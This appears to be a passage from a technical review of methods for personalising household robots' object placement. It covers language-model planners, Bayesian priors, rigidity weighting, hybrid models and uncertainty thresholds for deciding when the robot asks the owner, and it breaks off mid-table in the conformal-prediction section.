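TidyBot leaves the language model itself unchanged. Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Personalize*, retrained one instead. Their planner is a version of GPT-3.5 that decides what a simulated robot should do next, for example go to the mug, pick it up and place it in the cabinet. The training has two stages:

1. A program that knows the correct places demonstrates how to explore the house and put objects away one at a time. The planner trains on these demonstrations.
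2. The planner then attempts new tasks. An attempt earns +1 for putting an object in a correct place and −1 for removing an object that was already in one. The researchers keep the attempts with positive scores, train the planner on them and repeat the process.

The tests took place in four simulated homes from Housekeep. Han and colleagues scored the robot by dividing the net increase in correctly placed objects by the number misplaced at the start. If a robot starts with five misplaced objects, fixes two of them and misplaces one that was in a correct place, it scores (2 − 1) / 5, or 20%. A robot that misplaces more objects than it fixes gets a negative score.

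| Home | Before training | After demonstrations | After two rounds on its own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6% | 17.6% | 29.6% |
| 2 | −9.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| 3 | −4.0% | 24.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 | −30.2% | 25.7% | 20.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, and some of it had little to do with preferences, because before training the planner often got object names wrong or put steps in an order the robot couldn't carry out. In the fourth home, the later rounds didn't improve on the demonstrations, but the margins of error are wide because each home had only five test tasks.

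A bigger problem is that the planner learned a group's preferences instead of one user's. Han and colleagues motivate their work with a coffee mug that one household keeps on the dining table and another keeps in a kitchen cabinet. But their scores came from Housekeep's pooled annotations, so two robots trained this way for those households would receive identical feedback about the mug. The experiment does show that ratings can change what a planner does.

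In principle, the same training could use one owner's ratings, but the amount of feedback required would be a serious obstacle. Each round used 20 tasks with five runs of each, and an owner would have to watch all 100 runs, which the simulator could score automatically. Some of what the planner learned carries over between homes. After training in the fourth home, it scored 42.4% in the third, almost as well as when it had trained there. Training in the second home helped less in the first, where it scored 17.0%. A manufacturer could therefore do much of the training before delivery and leave only the personal part to the owner.

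Retraining still appears useful for current robots. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) uses 312 robot tasks to test programs that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. These programs were poor at following preferences they hadn't been trained on, but they could learn a preference through further training on demonstrations. The test covers only preferences that people can put into words, so it leaves out habits that an owner could show but not explain.

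### Tests on real people's shelves

Each of these methods originally had its own test, which makes the results hard to compare. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces a common test called PARSEC. It uses arrangements by 72 online workers in 15 simulated environments, including pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each worker arranged six different sets of objects in one environment. The test removes some or all of the objects from one arrangement and lets the robot study the other five. The robot then has to put the removed objects back where the worker had them. *Placement accuracy* is the share of removed objects that the robot puts on exactly the right surface.

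Ramachandruni and Chernova compared some of the real people's fridge arrangements with those of two invented users who followed rules like the ones in TidyBot's test. The real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next and differed from one another in more varied ways. Someone might always keep mugs together, for example, but put them on the left shelf one day and the right shelf the next.

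They also developed ContextSortLM to deal with this flexibility. A language model writes rules for each of the five earlier arrangements, then merges them into one list that can give an object several acceptable places. It chooses among these places based on what is already on the shelves. The table compares ContextSortLM with earlier methods for a new user. The first three methods use GPT-4 without training on PARSEC's data, while the other two were trained on other users' arrangements.

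| Method | Evidence about the user | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five earlier arrangements and the current shelves | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its questions | Five earlier arrangements and the current shelves | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, modified | One earlier arrangement | 0.44 |
| Collaborative filtering | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |

Both TidyBot and APRICOT had to be modified for PARSEC. TidyBot works from a single set of examples, so the researchers gave it one of the five earlier arrangements, picked at random. APRICOT normally asks the user questions when the examples are ambiguous, but in PARSEC the robot has to learn by observation, so the researchers used a version that writes one description of the user's preferences from the earlier arrangements and acts on it. Collin and Ayub (2026) repeat the scores for TidyBot, APRICOT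 and ContextSortLM in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, as a comparison for APOLLO, their own hybrid method.

The modifications probably made both methods less accurate. TidyBot scored 0.44 with a fifth of the available examples and no information about what was already on the shelves, and APRICOT scored 0.53 without its most distinctive feature. TidyBot's two tests also differed in the number of places and the examples provided, so the switch to real users is not the only possible reason its accuracy fell from 91% to 44%. Still, the invented users in the 91% test had clear rules that the language model could discover, and many real users may not.

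The low scores for collaborative filtering and NeatNet may also partly reflect a shortage of data. NeatNet trained on each environment separately, and with 72 users across 15 environments, each had only about five people. Abdo and colleagues, by contrast, had answers from more than a thousand people about a single set of groceries. Ramachandruni and Chernova argue that collaborative filtering also misses the organisation of the whole environment because it compares objects two at a time. For a new kind of furniture with few previous users, a language model's general knowledge seems to be the better starting point.

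If somebody uses two identical shelves interchangeably, PARSEC still counts one of them as wrong, so at an accuracy of 0.59, fewer than 41% of the placements might annoy the owner. When the shelves were fairly empty, every method was better at grouping objects as the person had than at choosing the exact surface.

Ramachandruni and Chernova also recruited 108 people to study users' earlier arrangements and judge the methods' predictions. On identical shelves in a single column, 41% of these raters thought ContextSortLM had matched the user's preferences perfectly, against 45% for the APRICOT variant. In environments with different kinds of surface, such as a fridge, the figures were 61% and 7%. The APRICOT variant tended to pile similar objects together, which matters more when each surface has its own purpose. But when the raters ranked the methods, few of the differences were statistically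 significant, which Ramachandruni and Chernova take as a sign that people tolerate reasonable variations. The raters were judging somebody else's shelves, though, and may be less tolerant in their own kitchens.

Because ContextSortLM accepts several places for one object, it can also mistake an accident for a preference. Ramachandruni and Chernova give the example of a user who has put a coffee mug in the fridge for no particular reason. The method can then treat the fridge as another good place for mugs. Five arrangements from one person may not be enough to tell a habit from an accident, but given general knowledge about kitchens, it is very unlikely that anyone wants their clean mugs in the fridge.

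## Combining the general and the personal prediction

A robot that finds one mug in the owner's fridge should still put clean mugs where nearly everyone keeps them. An upside-down cup in the cupboard is harder to judge, because plenty of people store cups that way. The robot needs to know how many upside-down cups it must see before it starts storing this owner's cups upside down, and the share of people who store cups upright isn't enough to determine that number.

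### Two towns with the same majority

In two imaginary towns, 80% of all cups are stored upright. In the casual town, people don't think much about how they store cups, and almost every household keeps about 80% of its cups upright. In the strict town, people have firm habits. Most households store nearly all their cups upright, and a minority store nearly all of them upside down. Counting all the cups in each town would not reveal this difference.

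Suppose a robot starts work in a kitchen in each town and finds two cups in the cupboard, both upside down. This is probably chance in the casual town, but probably the household's habit in the strict one.

A *beta distribution* uses two numbers, a and b, to describe how the share of upright cups varies across households in each town. The average share is a / (a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more closely households cluster around that average. Beta(8, 2) suits the casual town and Beta(0.8, 0.2) suits the strict one. Both have an average of 0.8, but only 2% of households in the casual town store most of their cups upside down, compared with 17% in the strict town.

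To learn about one household, the robot adds 1 to a for every upright cup it sees and 1 to b for every upside-down one. The probability that the next cup belongs upright is then

(a + upright cups seen) / (a + b + all cups seen)

After two upside-down cups, this comes to 8/12, or 0.67, in the casual town and 0.8/3, or 0.27, in the strict town.

| Cups seen, all upside down | P(upright), casual town | P(upright), strict town |
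|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

In the strict town, the robot should start storing cups upside down after seeing one stored that way, while in the casual town it should wait until it has seen seven. Even an accurate report of the 80% majority from a language model doesn't help the robot decide how many cups to wait for. The designer also needs the between-person spread, which is small in the casual town and large in the strict one.

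The spread also limits how much a robot can gain by learning about its owner. A robot that knew exactly what share of its owner's cups stand upright, and always chose the more common position, would match the owner on 80.2% of cups in the casual town and 89% in the strict town. In the casual town, a robot that stands every cup upright would already match 80%. Robots there can therefore gain almost nothing by learning about their owners, even though their initial predictions are wrong as often as any other robot's.

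The formula treats each cup as separate evidence. If a guest put both cups away after a party, where the cups are would be weak evidence of the owner's preferences, but the robot in the strict town would still change its behaviour.

### Learning how much people differ

The same calculation can be written as a weighted average:

prediction = Z × (share upright in this kitchen) + (1 − Z) × (share upright in general)

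Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of cups the robot has seen in this kitchen, and K is a + b. After two cups, the kitchen's own record has a weight of one-sixth in the casual town, where K = 10, and two-thirds in the strict town, where K = 1.

Insurers face a similar problem when a customer has had only a few years of claims. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, uses this weighted average to combine a customer's own losses with the rate for similar customers. In one standard version of the method,

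K = average variance within a household / variance between households

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the casual town, the variance is 0.145 within households and 0.0145 between them, so K is 10. For the strict town both are 0.08, so K is 1. According to the Society of Actuaries, a more uniform group justifies more weight on the group's rate, while a more erratic individual record justifies less weight on that record. A household's own habits therefore count most when the household is consistent and its neighbours differ from it.

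A robot can learn the right value of K from other homes instead of starting with it. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) shows how, using bags of black and white marbles. Its model keeps one number for the average colour across all bags and another for how uniform each bag is. After ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, the model needs only one black marble from a new bag to predict that nearly all the marbles in that bag are black. If the earlier bags were instead twenty mixed ones in which about a quarter of the marbles were black, it still predicts more white marbles than black in the new bag after drawing a black one. A version with a fixed uniformity number makes the same prediction in both cases, because it learns nothing from the earlier bags that it can apply to a new one.

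If kitchens are the bags and cups are the marbles, a manufacturer with records from twenty kitchens could work out which kind of town it was selling to. The model of Kemp and colleagues also learns uniformity separately for each property, such as colour and material. A robot could learn in the same way that households are strict about which way up a cup goes but casual about which way the handle points. It would then adapt quickly to how a user orients cups and slowly to how they point the handles.

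The records would have to include several observations from each household, and published measurements mostly don't. Fashae and colleagues, in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange the same objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. They compared each pair of people by dividing the number of placements the two shared by the number of distinct placements they made between them. Two people who each place twelve objects and agree on six share six of eighteen distinct placements, or 0.33. The kitchen average was also 0.33, so two people typically agreed on about half the objects. The living room average was 0.22, or agreement on a little over a third.

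These figures show that people disagree a lot, but not why. The disagreement could be strict, with each person following firm habits that differ from other people's, or casual, with each person likely to do it differently next week. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same people put away the same things repeatedly. PARSEC, the test built on real people's arrangements, comes closer with six arrangements per person, but each uses a different set of objects. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared people with themselves as well as with others, but only for five people and one fridge.

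### Weighting by how fixed an object's place is

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, set the weight from people's own ratings. Their system, PerSim, helps a robot find mislaid things such as mugs, phones and keys, so it predicts where residents leave objects, which may not be where they want them. If a mug is on the bedside table, that location counts as correct even if the owner would prefer the mug in the kitchen.

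The ratings measure *placement rigidity*, which is how fixed an object's place is, on a scale from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). PerSim mixes two predictions about which room an object is in:

P(room) = α × personal prediction + (1 − α) × general prediction

α = clip((4.3 − rigidity) / 0.5, 0, 1)

"Clip" means any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The robot uses only the general prediction for objects rated 4.3 or higher, such as a toothbrush, and only the personal prediction for objects rated 3.8 or lower, such as a phone charger. For ratings in between, it combines the two.

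Li and colleagues put the mug between the limits. Suppose its rating is 4.1, so that α = (4.3 − 4.1) / 0.5 = 0.4, and suppose the two predictions are as follows (these figures are invented):

| Room | General | Personal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 70% | 40% | 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58% |
| Bedroom | 10% | 45% | 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 10% = 24% |
| Living room | 20% | 15% | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 20% = 18% |

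Using only the general prediction, the robot would search the kitchen, then the living room, then the bedroom, whereas it would start in the bedroom if it used only the personal prediction. Using the mixture of the two, it searches the kitchen first and the bedroom second.

To build the predictions, Li and colleagues recruited 200 people, who took a ten-question personality test and reported which rooms each of 15 everyday objects turns up in, what lies near it and how fixed its place is. Observing people at home for weeks would have been intrusive, so the researchers trained a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the answers and used it to simulate residents. It generated two weeks of object movements for sixteen combinations of personality traits in five virtual homes. The researchers then trained the personal predictor on the resulting 27,976 actions. The general prediction is how often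 each object turns up in each room across the population.

The table shows how often each predictor's first choice of room was right, and how much less the robot searched than it did with the general prediction alone. The amount of searching is the number of rooms the robot enters, plus half a point for each of five suggested landmarks that isn't near the object.

| Objects | Room accuracy, general | Room accuracy, personal | Search cost, personal only | Search cost, mixture |
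|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, such as a toothbrush | 78.4% | 78.0% | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| In between, such as a mug | 52.1% | 54.3% | −5.5% | −6.4% |
| Variable, such as a charger | 47.8% | 61.0% | −11.6% | −12.0% |
| All | | | −7.3% | −7.8% |

Personal predictions helped most with variable objects, as Li and colleagues expected. The case for mixing is weaker, because the mixture saved only half a percentage point more than the personal prediction alone, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for these savings. For fixed objects the mixture did slightly worse. In that group α is 0, so the robot searches rooms in the same order as with the general prediction, and the 3.7% saving must come from better landmarks. For variable objects α is 1, so the mixed and personal-only versions should search rooms in the same order, and something other than mixing room predictions must explain the difference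 between 11.6% and 12.0%.

### What PerSim's tests can show

The figures for room accuracy and search effort both come from simulated residents. The 13-point gain on variable objects shows that the predictor recovered a link between personality and placement that Gemini had built into those residents. The link may be weaker in real homes. Li and colleagues also tested the personal predictor against the 200 participants' own reports, and it predicted the right room 61.1% of the time. But they used this test to compare two ways of entering personality scores, and they didn't report the general prediction's accuracy on the same reports. Those participants' answers had also helped to train the simulator.

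The participants then compared the general and personal predictions without knowing which was which. They called 15.3% of the comparisons a tie. Of the rest, the personal prediction won 28.4% for fixed objects and 36.3% for variable ones. Li and colleagues emphasise this rise of 7.9 percentage points, which is statistically significant and fits their idea that personalising matters more when an object's place varies more. They also argue that the personal prediction doesn't need to win overall, since people share many habits.

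That argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives the general prediction no weight for variable objects. People preferred that prediction in nearly two-thirds of the untied comparisons about those objects. If their judgements are a fair guide, α should rise as rigidity falls, but by less than it does. Li and colleagues chose the limits of 3.8 and 4.3 because the ratings had natural gaps there. This protects them from the charge of adjusting the limits to get good results, but it gives little reason to think that these limits are the best ones.

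PerSim also uses an unusual kind of personal information, a resident's scores on the *Big Five* traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). These scores show which other people the resident resembles, so the prediction is closer to a general prior for a narrower group, like the guess from an owner's age in the New Zealand cup survey. Two neighbours with identical scores would get identical predictions, even if one of them had kept her mug by the bed for ten years.

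A designer could replace the personality prediction with one based on the household's own record, but α would then need to change too. In PerSim, α depends only on the object, so a mug with an α of 0.4 keeps that value whether the robot has seen it twice or two hundred times. The actuaries' Z grows with every observation, which makes more sense when the personal prediction improves as the robot learns.

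PerSim makes its general prediction by counting where objects turn up, so it also doesn't show how much weight to give a language model's common sense. Li and colleagues suggest testing a language model's prediction as a stronger alternative.

### Fixed places that differ between homes

Placement rigidity is easy to confuse with between-person spread. A rigidity rating measures how consistently people place an object in their own homes, not whether other people keep it in the same place. If residents of the two imaginary towns rated how fixed their cups' orientation is, the strict town would give high ratings and the casual town low ones, and PerSim's formula would give the wrong result in both.

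| Matter | Is each household consistent? | Do households agree? | PerSim's formula uses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush in the bathroom | Yes | Yes | General prediction | General prediction |
| Cup orientation, strict town | Yes | No | General prediction | Personal prediction |
| Cup orientation, casual town | No | Yes | Personal prediction | General prediction |
| Charger left in various rooms | No | No | Personal prediction | Personal prediction |

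In the strict town, the formula would make the robot stand every cup upright, even in households that have never stored one that way. Those owners have the firmest habits, so they would probably mind most, and the robot could have learned their habit from one or two cups.

In PerSim's tests, rigidity seems to have worked as a substitute for spread because the objects that stay put were also the ones people agree about. For example, almost everyone who keeps a toothbrush in a fixed room keeps it in the bathroom. The general prediction was right about the room for 78.4% of fixed objects but only 47.8% of variable ones. This overlap is likely to break down at a finer level of detail. Most households keep cups in the kitchen, but each may always use a different shelf.

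The missing information would be easy to collect. Li and colleagues asked each participant where their objects turn up, so the same survey could show how much participants disagree about each object. A designer could then use both measures to set the weight, and have the robot personalise quickly only where each person is consistent but people differ from one another.

### Consulting a language model on close calls

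APOLLO, the hybrid method from Collin and Ayub, uses a small personal model for most decisions and consults a language model when the personal model's two best options are nearly tied, rather than averaging the two models' predictions.

Collin and Ayub train the personal model from scratch for each user and each room, using only that user's earlier arrangements. They take objects out of a finished arrangement and train the model to put them back. It learns a list of 32 numbers for every object and every surface. To place a cup, it works through each shelf in turn:

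1. It takes the shelf's own list and adds the average of the lists for the objects already on that shelf.
2. It adds an adjustment for how the rest of the room looks.
3. It measures how well the result matches the cup's list.

A shelf scores well if the owner usually keeps cups there, or if it holds things that the owner usually keeps with cups. The model converts the scores into probabilities and compares the two highest:

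margin = p₁ − p₂

If the margin is below a chosen threshold, the robot uses the language model's prediction. Otherwise it uses the personal model's. Suppose the personal model gives a cup a probability of 0.46 for the middle shelf, 0.38 for the top shelf and 0.16 for the bottom shelf. The margin between the top two is 0.08. This is below the threshold of 0.15 that Collin and Ayub used on PARSEC, so the robot would use the language model's prediction. It is above the threshold of 0.05 that they used on their own test, so the robot would put the cup on the middle shelf.

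On PARSEC, APOLLO put 61% of the removed objects on the right surface, compared with 59% for both the personal model alone and ContextSortLM, the language-model method described earlier. APOLLO sent 23.15% of objects to the language model. The two-point overall gain implies that the language model's accuracy on those objects was about nine percentage points higher than the personal model's. Because the published scores are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from about four to thirteen points.

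The gain may be slightly overstated. Collin and Ayub chose the thresholds by trying different values on predictions the two models had already made. If the same predictions produced the final scores, the thresholds fit that test better than they would fit new households.

APOLLO's speed is easier to defend than its accuracy, because the personal model runs on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second. Collin and Ayub estimate that APOLLO is 4.3 times as fast as ContextSortLM on PARSEC. They get this figure by scaling the language model's running time to the 23% of objects it handles, but those objects come from 62% of the scenes. If each of those scenes needs a full request to the language model, APOLLO would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

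### Two personal predictions

The language model in APOLLO uses the user's habits as well as general common sense. Its prompt has the same structure as ContextSortLM's, so it works from the same five earlier arrangements as the personal model. The 59% scores are therefore a comparison of two methods that both learn from one person's history, and only the language model adds general knowledge.

A program that starts with no knowledge of kitchens did as well as GPT-4 when given the same examples. Five arrangements may be enough for a robot to learn most of what it can about where a person puts things, so that general knowledge adds little. Or general knowledge may help GPT-4, but GPT-4 may be worse at picking up the details of one person's habits, so that the two effects cancel out. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test a language model on the same objects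 with no user history. TidyBot's lower score doesn't settle the question, because TidyBot is also given one of the user's arrangements.

The language model's advantage on close calls probably comes partly from unfamiliar objects. If none of the five arrangements includes a gravy boat, the personal model's numbers for it are close to arbitrary. The language model can classify a gravy boat as tableware and apply the owner's rule for jugs or bowls.

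### Leaving things where they are

In PARSEC, the robot must place every object it is given. A real owner may want some things left alone, such as a cup of pens that belongs on a desk rather than in a cupboard. Collin and Ayub created a second test, APOR, in which leaving an object unplaced can be correct.

All the arrangements in APOR come from a language model, Gemma, which simulated thirty users with ten styles of organising. One style puts things only on low and mid-level surfaces within reach, another fills every surface, and a third keeps most objects out of the room. The arrangements cover five kinds of room and draw on a set of 581 objects. Gemma left so many objects unplaced that Collin and Ayub randomly removed 60% of them from the data. The robot again gets five earlier arrangements from the same user in the same room.

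| Method | All decisions | Objects to place | Objects to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Personal model only | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The language model was better than the personal model at deciding where things go, but worse at deciding what to leave alone. Consulting the language model raised the personal model's accuracy on objects to place from 17% to 25%, but lowered its accuracy on objects to leave alone from 56% to 47%. The overall gain was one point. In the most complicated rooms, APOLLO scored 0.33, below the personal model's 0.34.

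All these scores look poor compared with what a robot would score by doing nothing. Collin and Ayub list how often each style of user wants an object left alone. The average across the ten styles is about 30%, so a robot that never moved anything would score roughly 0.30 overall, which is better than the language model. For the user who keeps most objects out of the room, it would get about 72% right, compared with 77% for both the personal model and APOLLO. Part of the personal model's success may come from a general tendency to leave things alone when users often want that.

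Even with a threshold of only 0.05, APOLLO sent 57% of APOR's objects to the language model because the personal model's predictions for them were almost evenly split. The splits probably arose because five arrangements of at most twenty objects each can't cover a catalogue of 581. Using the language model this often reduces the estimated speed advantage to 1.8 times.

Collin and Ayub warn that APOR isn't a substitute for tests with real users. A language model's portrayal of someone who loves clutter may be tidier, or more consistently cluttered, than a real person. But real owners surely want robots to leave some things alone, which a method that always finds a place for everything would not do.

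### Common sense as a weight or a filter

Under APOLLO's rule, the robot consults the language model only when the personal model is undecided, so a larger language model wouldn't help when the personal model is confident but wrong. If the robot has twice seen the owner's mug in the fridge, where it was left by accident, the personal model may give the fridge a probability of 80% and the cupboard 10%. The margin between them is 0.70, so the robot doesn't consult the language model and puts the mug back in the fridge.

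Fashae and colleagues avoid this by including common sense in every decision. Their planner scores each arrangement on the four considerations described earlier, with GPT-4 supplying the score for common sense, and adds them up:

total = w₁ × fit with the space + w₂ × easy reach + w₃ × grouping + w₄ × common sense

The weights come from the user's answers to a questionnaire, so the system can give common sense more influence for one person than for another. For one participant, easy reach had the largest weight (0.40) and common sense the smallest (0.08), while the other two weights were 0.34 and 0.18.

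With weights like these, convenience can still outweigh common sense. Suppose a robot is putting away a clean mug, and the fridge scores 0.1 for common sense and 0.9 for easy reach, while the cupboard scores 0.9 and 0.6. These scores are invented, and the two places are equal on the other two considerations. The cupboard leads by 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 on common sense, but the fridge leads by 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 on easy reach, so the mug goes in the fridge. For a user who weights all four considerations equally, the mug would go in the cupboard, because its lead on common sense would be 0.20 and the fridge's lead on easy reach would be 0.075.

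The planner did fairly well for the four participants whose results Fashae and colleagues describe in detail. It chose the same place as the person for 40% to 90% of objects, and for 80% with the participant who cared most about easy reach. Four people are too few to show how much the weights contributed.

Across all 63 participants, common sense seemed to matter less than fit and easy reach. People gave it lower ratings, and those ratings didn't significantly predict how satisfied they were with an arrangement. Common sense also appeared in only 7% of the reasons people gave for their satisfaction. But people seldom mention what they take for granted, such as the cups not being on the floor.

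Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense works more like a filter, ruling out some places before other considerations determine the choice among the rest. A household robot could use a general prior in the same way, first removing any option that almost nobody would want, such as the floor, and then using the personal model to choose from what remains. The cut-off would have to be low, because a robot that removed every option with less than 50% support could never learn to store glasses rim down for the 47% of poll respondents who do so. A cut-off of 1% would keep both ways up and still remove the floor.

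Even a low cut-off would sometimes overrule a real preference. Some people chill their beer mugs in the fridge, and a robot that relied only on the rule that clean mugs belong in cupboards would keep taking them out. When the personal model strongly predicts something that common sense rules out, the robot can't tell from either prediction whether it has seen an accident or a habit, but it can find out by asking the owner one question.

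## Using uncertainty to decide when to ask

A robot can find out whether its owner wants clean mugs in the fridge by asking, but it can't ask about every object. The most common rule is to ask when its prediction is uncertain and otherwise to act. To apply this rule, a designer needs a way to measure that uncertainty and a threshold above which the robot should ask.

### Measuring doubt with entropy

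The usual measure is *entropy*, a number that shows how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over all of them. The result is in bits. If the model gives "upright" 80% and "upside down" 20%, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

| P(upright) | P(upside down) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
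| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 53% | 47% | 0.997 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.29 |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

If the designer sets the threshold at 0.5 bits, a robot whose general prior matches the Martha Stewart poll (53% to 47%) will ask which way up the cups go. With a prior of 95% upright, the robot will stand them upright without asking.

### Finding a preference that the instruction leaves out

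Robots often learn chores by imitating demonstrations. Like the examples an owner gives TidyBot, these don't include the reasons behind them. Suppose someone steers a robot through the task "throw away the can" twice. They take it straight to the bin when there is a shirt on the floor, but go around when there is a drill. Neither object is in the instruction, so the robot has to work out why the routes differed.

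Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, combine a language model with an entropy threshold to do this:

1. The system compares two demonstrations of the same instruction. It checks that the movements differ by more than a set distance, and that the instruction alone would pick out the same relevant objects in both scenes. If both are true, a preference that the user hasn't mentioned is probably affecting what they do.
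2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and how they differ. It suggests preferences that could explain the change, with confidence scores that add up to 1.
3. The system calculates the entropy of those scores. If it is below 1.0, the system adopts the likeliest preference. Otherwise, it asks the user to describe the preference in words.
4. GPT-4 uses the preference to decide which objects matter. The system masks everything else in the camera image, and the robot learns the task from these simplified images.

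The scores in this table are invented, but the two cases come from Peng and colleagues:

| Case | Possible explanations | Entropy in bits | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers around a drill | Avoid electronics 0.85, avoid sharp things 0.10, keep to open floor 0.05 | 0.75 | Adopts "avoid electronics" |
| The user wants "my favourite object" picked up | Five objects, 0.20 each | 2.32 | Asks the user |

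General knowledge is enough for the drill, because many people would steer a robot around electronics for the same reason, but the robot can't infer a user's favourite object that way.

Peng and colleagues first tested the system in simulation, without letting the robot ask questions, on nine preferences they assumed most people share. These included sweeping food around a hot stove and picking up ripe tomatoes. The robot learned each preference from twenty demonstrations, half of which included the relevant feature. It tended to do better than robots that learned from the whole image or from the instruction alone, but the difference was significant for only four of the nine, and each test used just five scenes.

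Peng and colleagues then added three personal preferences: a favourite food, a preferred dish and a kind of object to avoid. The entropy of GPT-4's explanations was significantly higher for these than for the nine shared preferences, as expected if high entropy is a good reason to ask. They chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing this result, so it may separate shared from personal preferences less cleanly on new tasks.

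In a user study with six household scenarios, twelve participants found it significantly less demanding and less frustrating to describe a preference in a sentence than to edit a list of relevant features. Robots that used these descriptions also performed better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess, although the paper reports a significance test only against robots given the instruction alone. The study shows that answers help, but because participants described their preferences in every scenario, it does not show that entropy is a good way to decide when to ask.

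The last test used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The demonstrations showed it going around a drill but straight past a shirt. Spot then went around a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, both of which were new to it. It also learned to put drinks containers in a recycling bin when there was one. Peng and colleagues report that it completed both tasks consistently, but they give no success rate. Most failures came from poor descriptions of the camera image. Spot used GPT-4's best guess throughout, so it didn't ask any questions in this test either.

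A threshold of 1.0 bit would work badly for the cup. The entropy of two options can't exceed 1 bit, and the 53% to 47% split has an entropy of 0.997 bits, so the robot would stand the cup upright without asking. The maximum entropy for n options is log₂ n, so the same threshold is easier to exceed when the list is longer.

### Adjusting for the number of options

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a threshold that grows with the number of options. Their system, BALI, helps a person cook without knowing which dish they have in mind. It has only what the person says, such as "I want something healthy", and what they do, such as fetching oats. A language model lists the dishes that would fit and scores each one. The robot asks a question when

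H > C · log(number of plausible dishes)

The logarithm is the highest possible entropy for that many dishes, so C is the fraction of the maximum at which the robot asks. Ghose and colleagues call C the interruption cost. It is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from asking several questions in a row.

Suppose four dishes have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Their entropy is 1.85 bits, and the maximum for four dishes is 2. If C is 1 just after a question, the threshold is 2 bits and the robot doesn't ask. If C has fallen to 0.5 a few turns later, the threshold is 1 bit and the robot asks. With the same C of 0.5, it would also ask about a cup with a 53% to 47% split, since the entropy of 0.997 bits is well above the threshold of 0.5 bits. Unlike the expected-cost rules in the next section, this rule doesn't account for how much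 a mistake would matter.

BALI picks the question that should reduce entropy most. If a user might be making oatmeal or a fruit parfait, it could ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled, because either answer would leave only one likely dish.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions based on 30 recipes. The robot added 4.90 unnecessary steps per session when it asked no questions, 4.10 when it asked questions using a small language model, and 3.12 when it used a larger one. It asked an average of 1.94 questions in sessions that needed about 23 steps. Its first choice of dish was right 57.5% of the time without questions and 75% to 79% of the time with them.

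The paper also reports that when the robot could ask questions, it made its last wrong guess within the first 7% of a session. That doesn't fit an accuracy of 79% unless the timings leave out some sessions. The count of unnecessary steps is probably the better guide to how much the questions helped.

When the robot had a full list of the recipes and many ways of cooking each one, asking questions reduced unnecessary steps from 0.12 per session to none. Organizing cupboards may be closer to this situation than cooking is, because the robot can see every shelf a cup could go on. But the simulated cooks made no mistakes, and the only trials with real people involved three members of the research group. In one trial, the robot asked whether the cook would use the pan or the bowl. The answer helped it settle on salad as the recipe, although the cook still marked one later step as a mistake.

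### Setting the threshold from known answers

An entropy threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate. A model may assign 95% confidence to answers that are right only 53% of the time, and the robot then won't ask when it should. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using cases where the right answer is known.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, apply conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Their method is called KnowNo, and it works as follows:

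1. The researchers collect *calibration scenes*, which are examples of the situations the robot will face. A person marks the right action in each one.
2. For each scene, the language model suggests four actions. The system adds "an option not listed here" and has the model choose by letter, which avoids the penalty on long phrases.
3. Each calibration scene gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means the model thought the right action was unlikely.
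4. The researchers choose an error rate ε and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

Suppose a designer has nine calibration scenes and accepts an error rate of 20%. In these scenes, the model's probabilities for the right action were 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The cutoff is the score at position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, counting from the lowest, which is 0.65. The robot therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

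| New object | Middle shelf | Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
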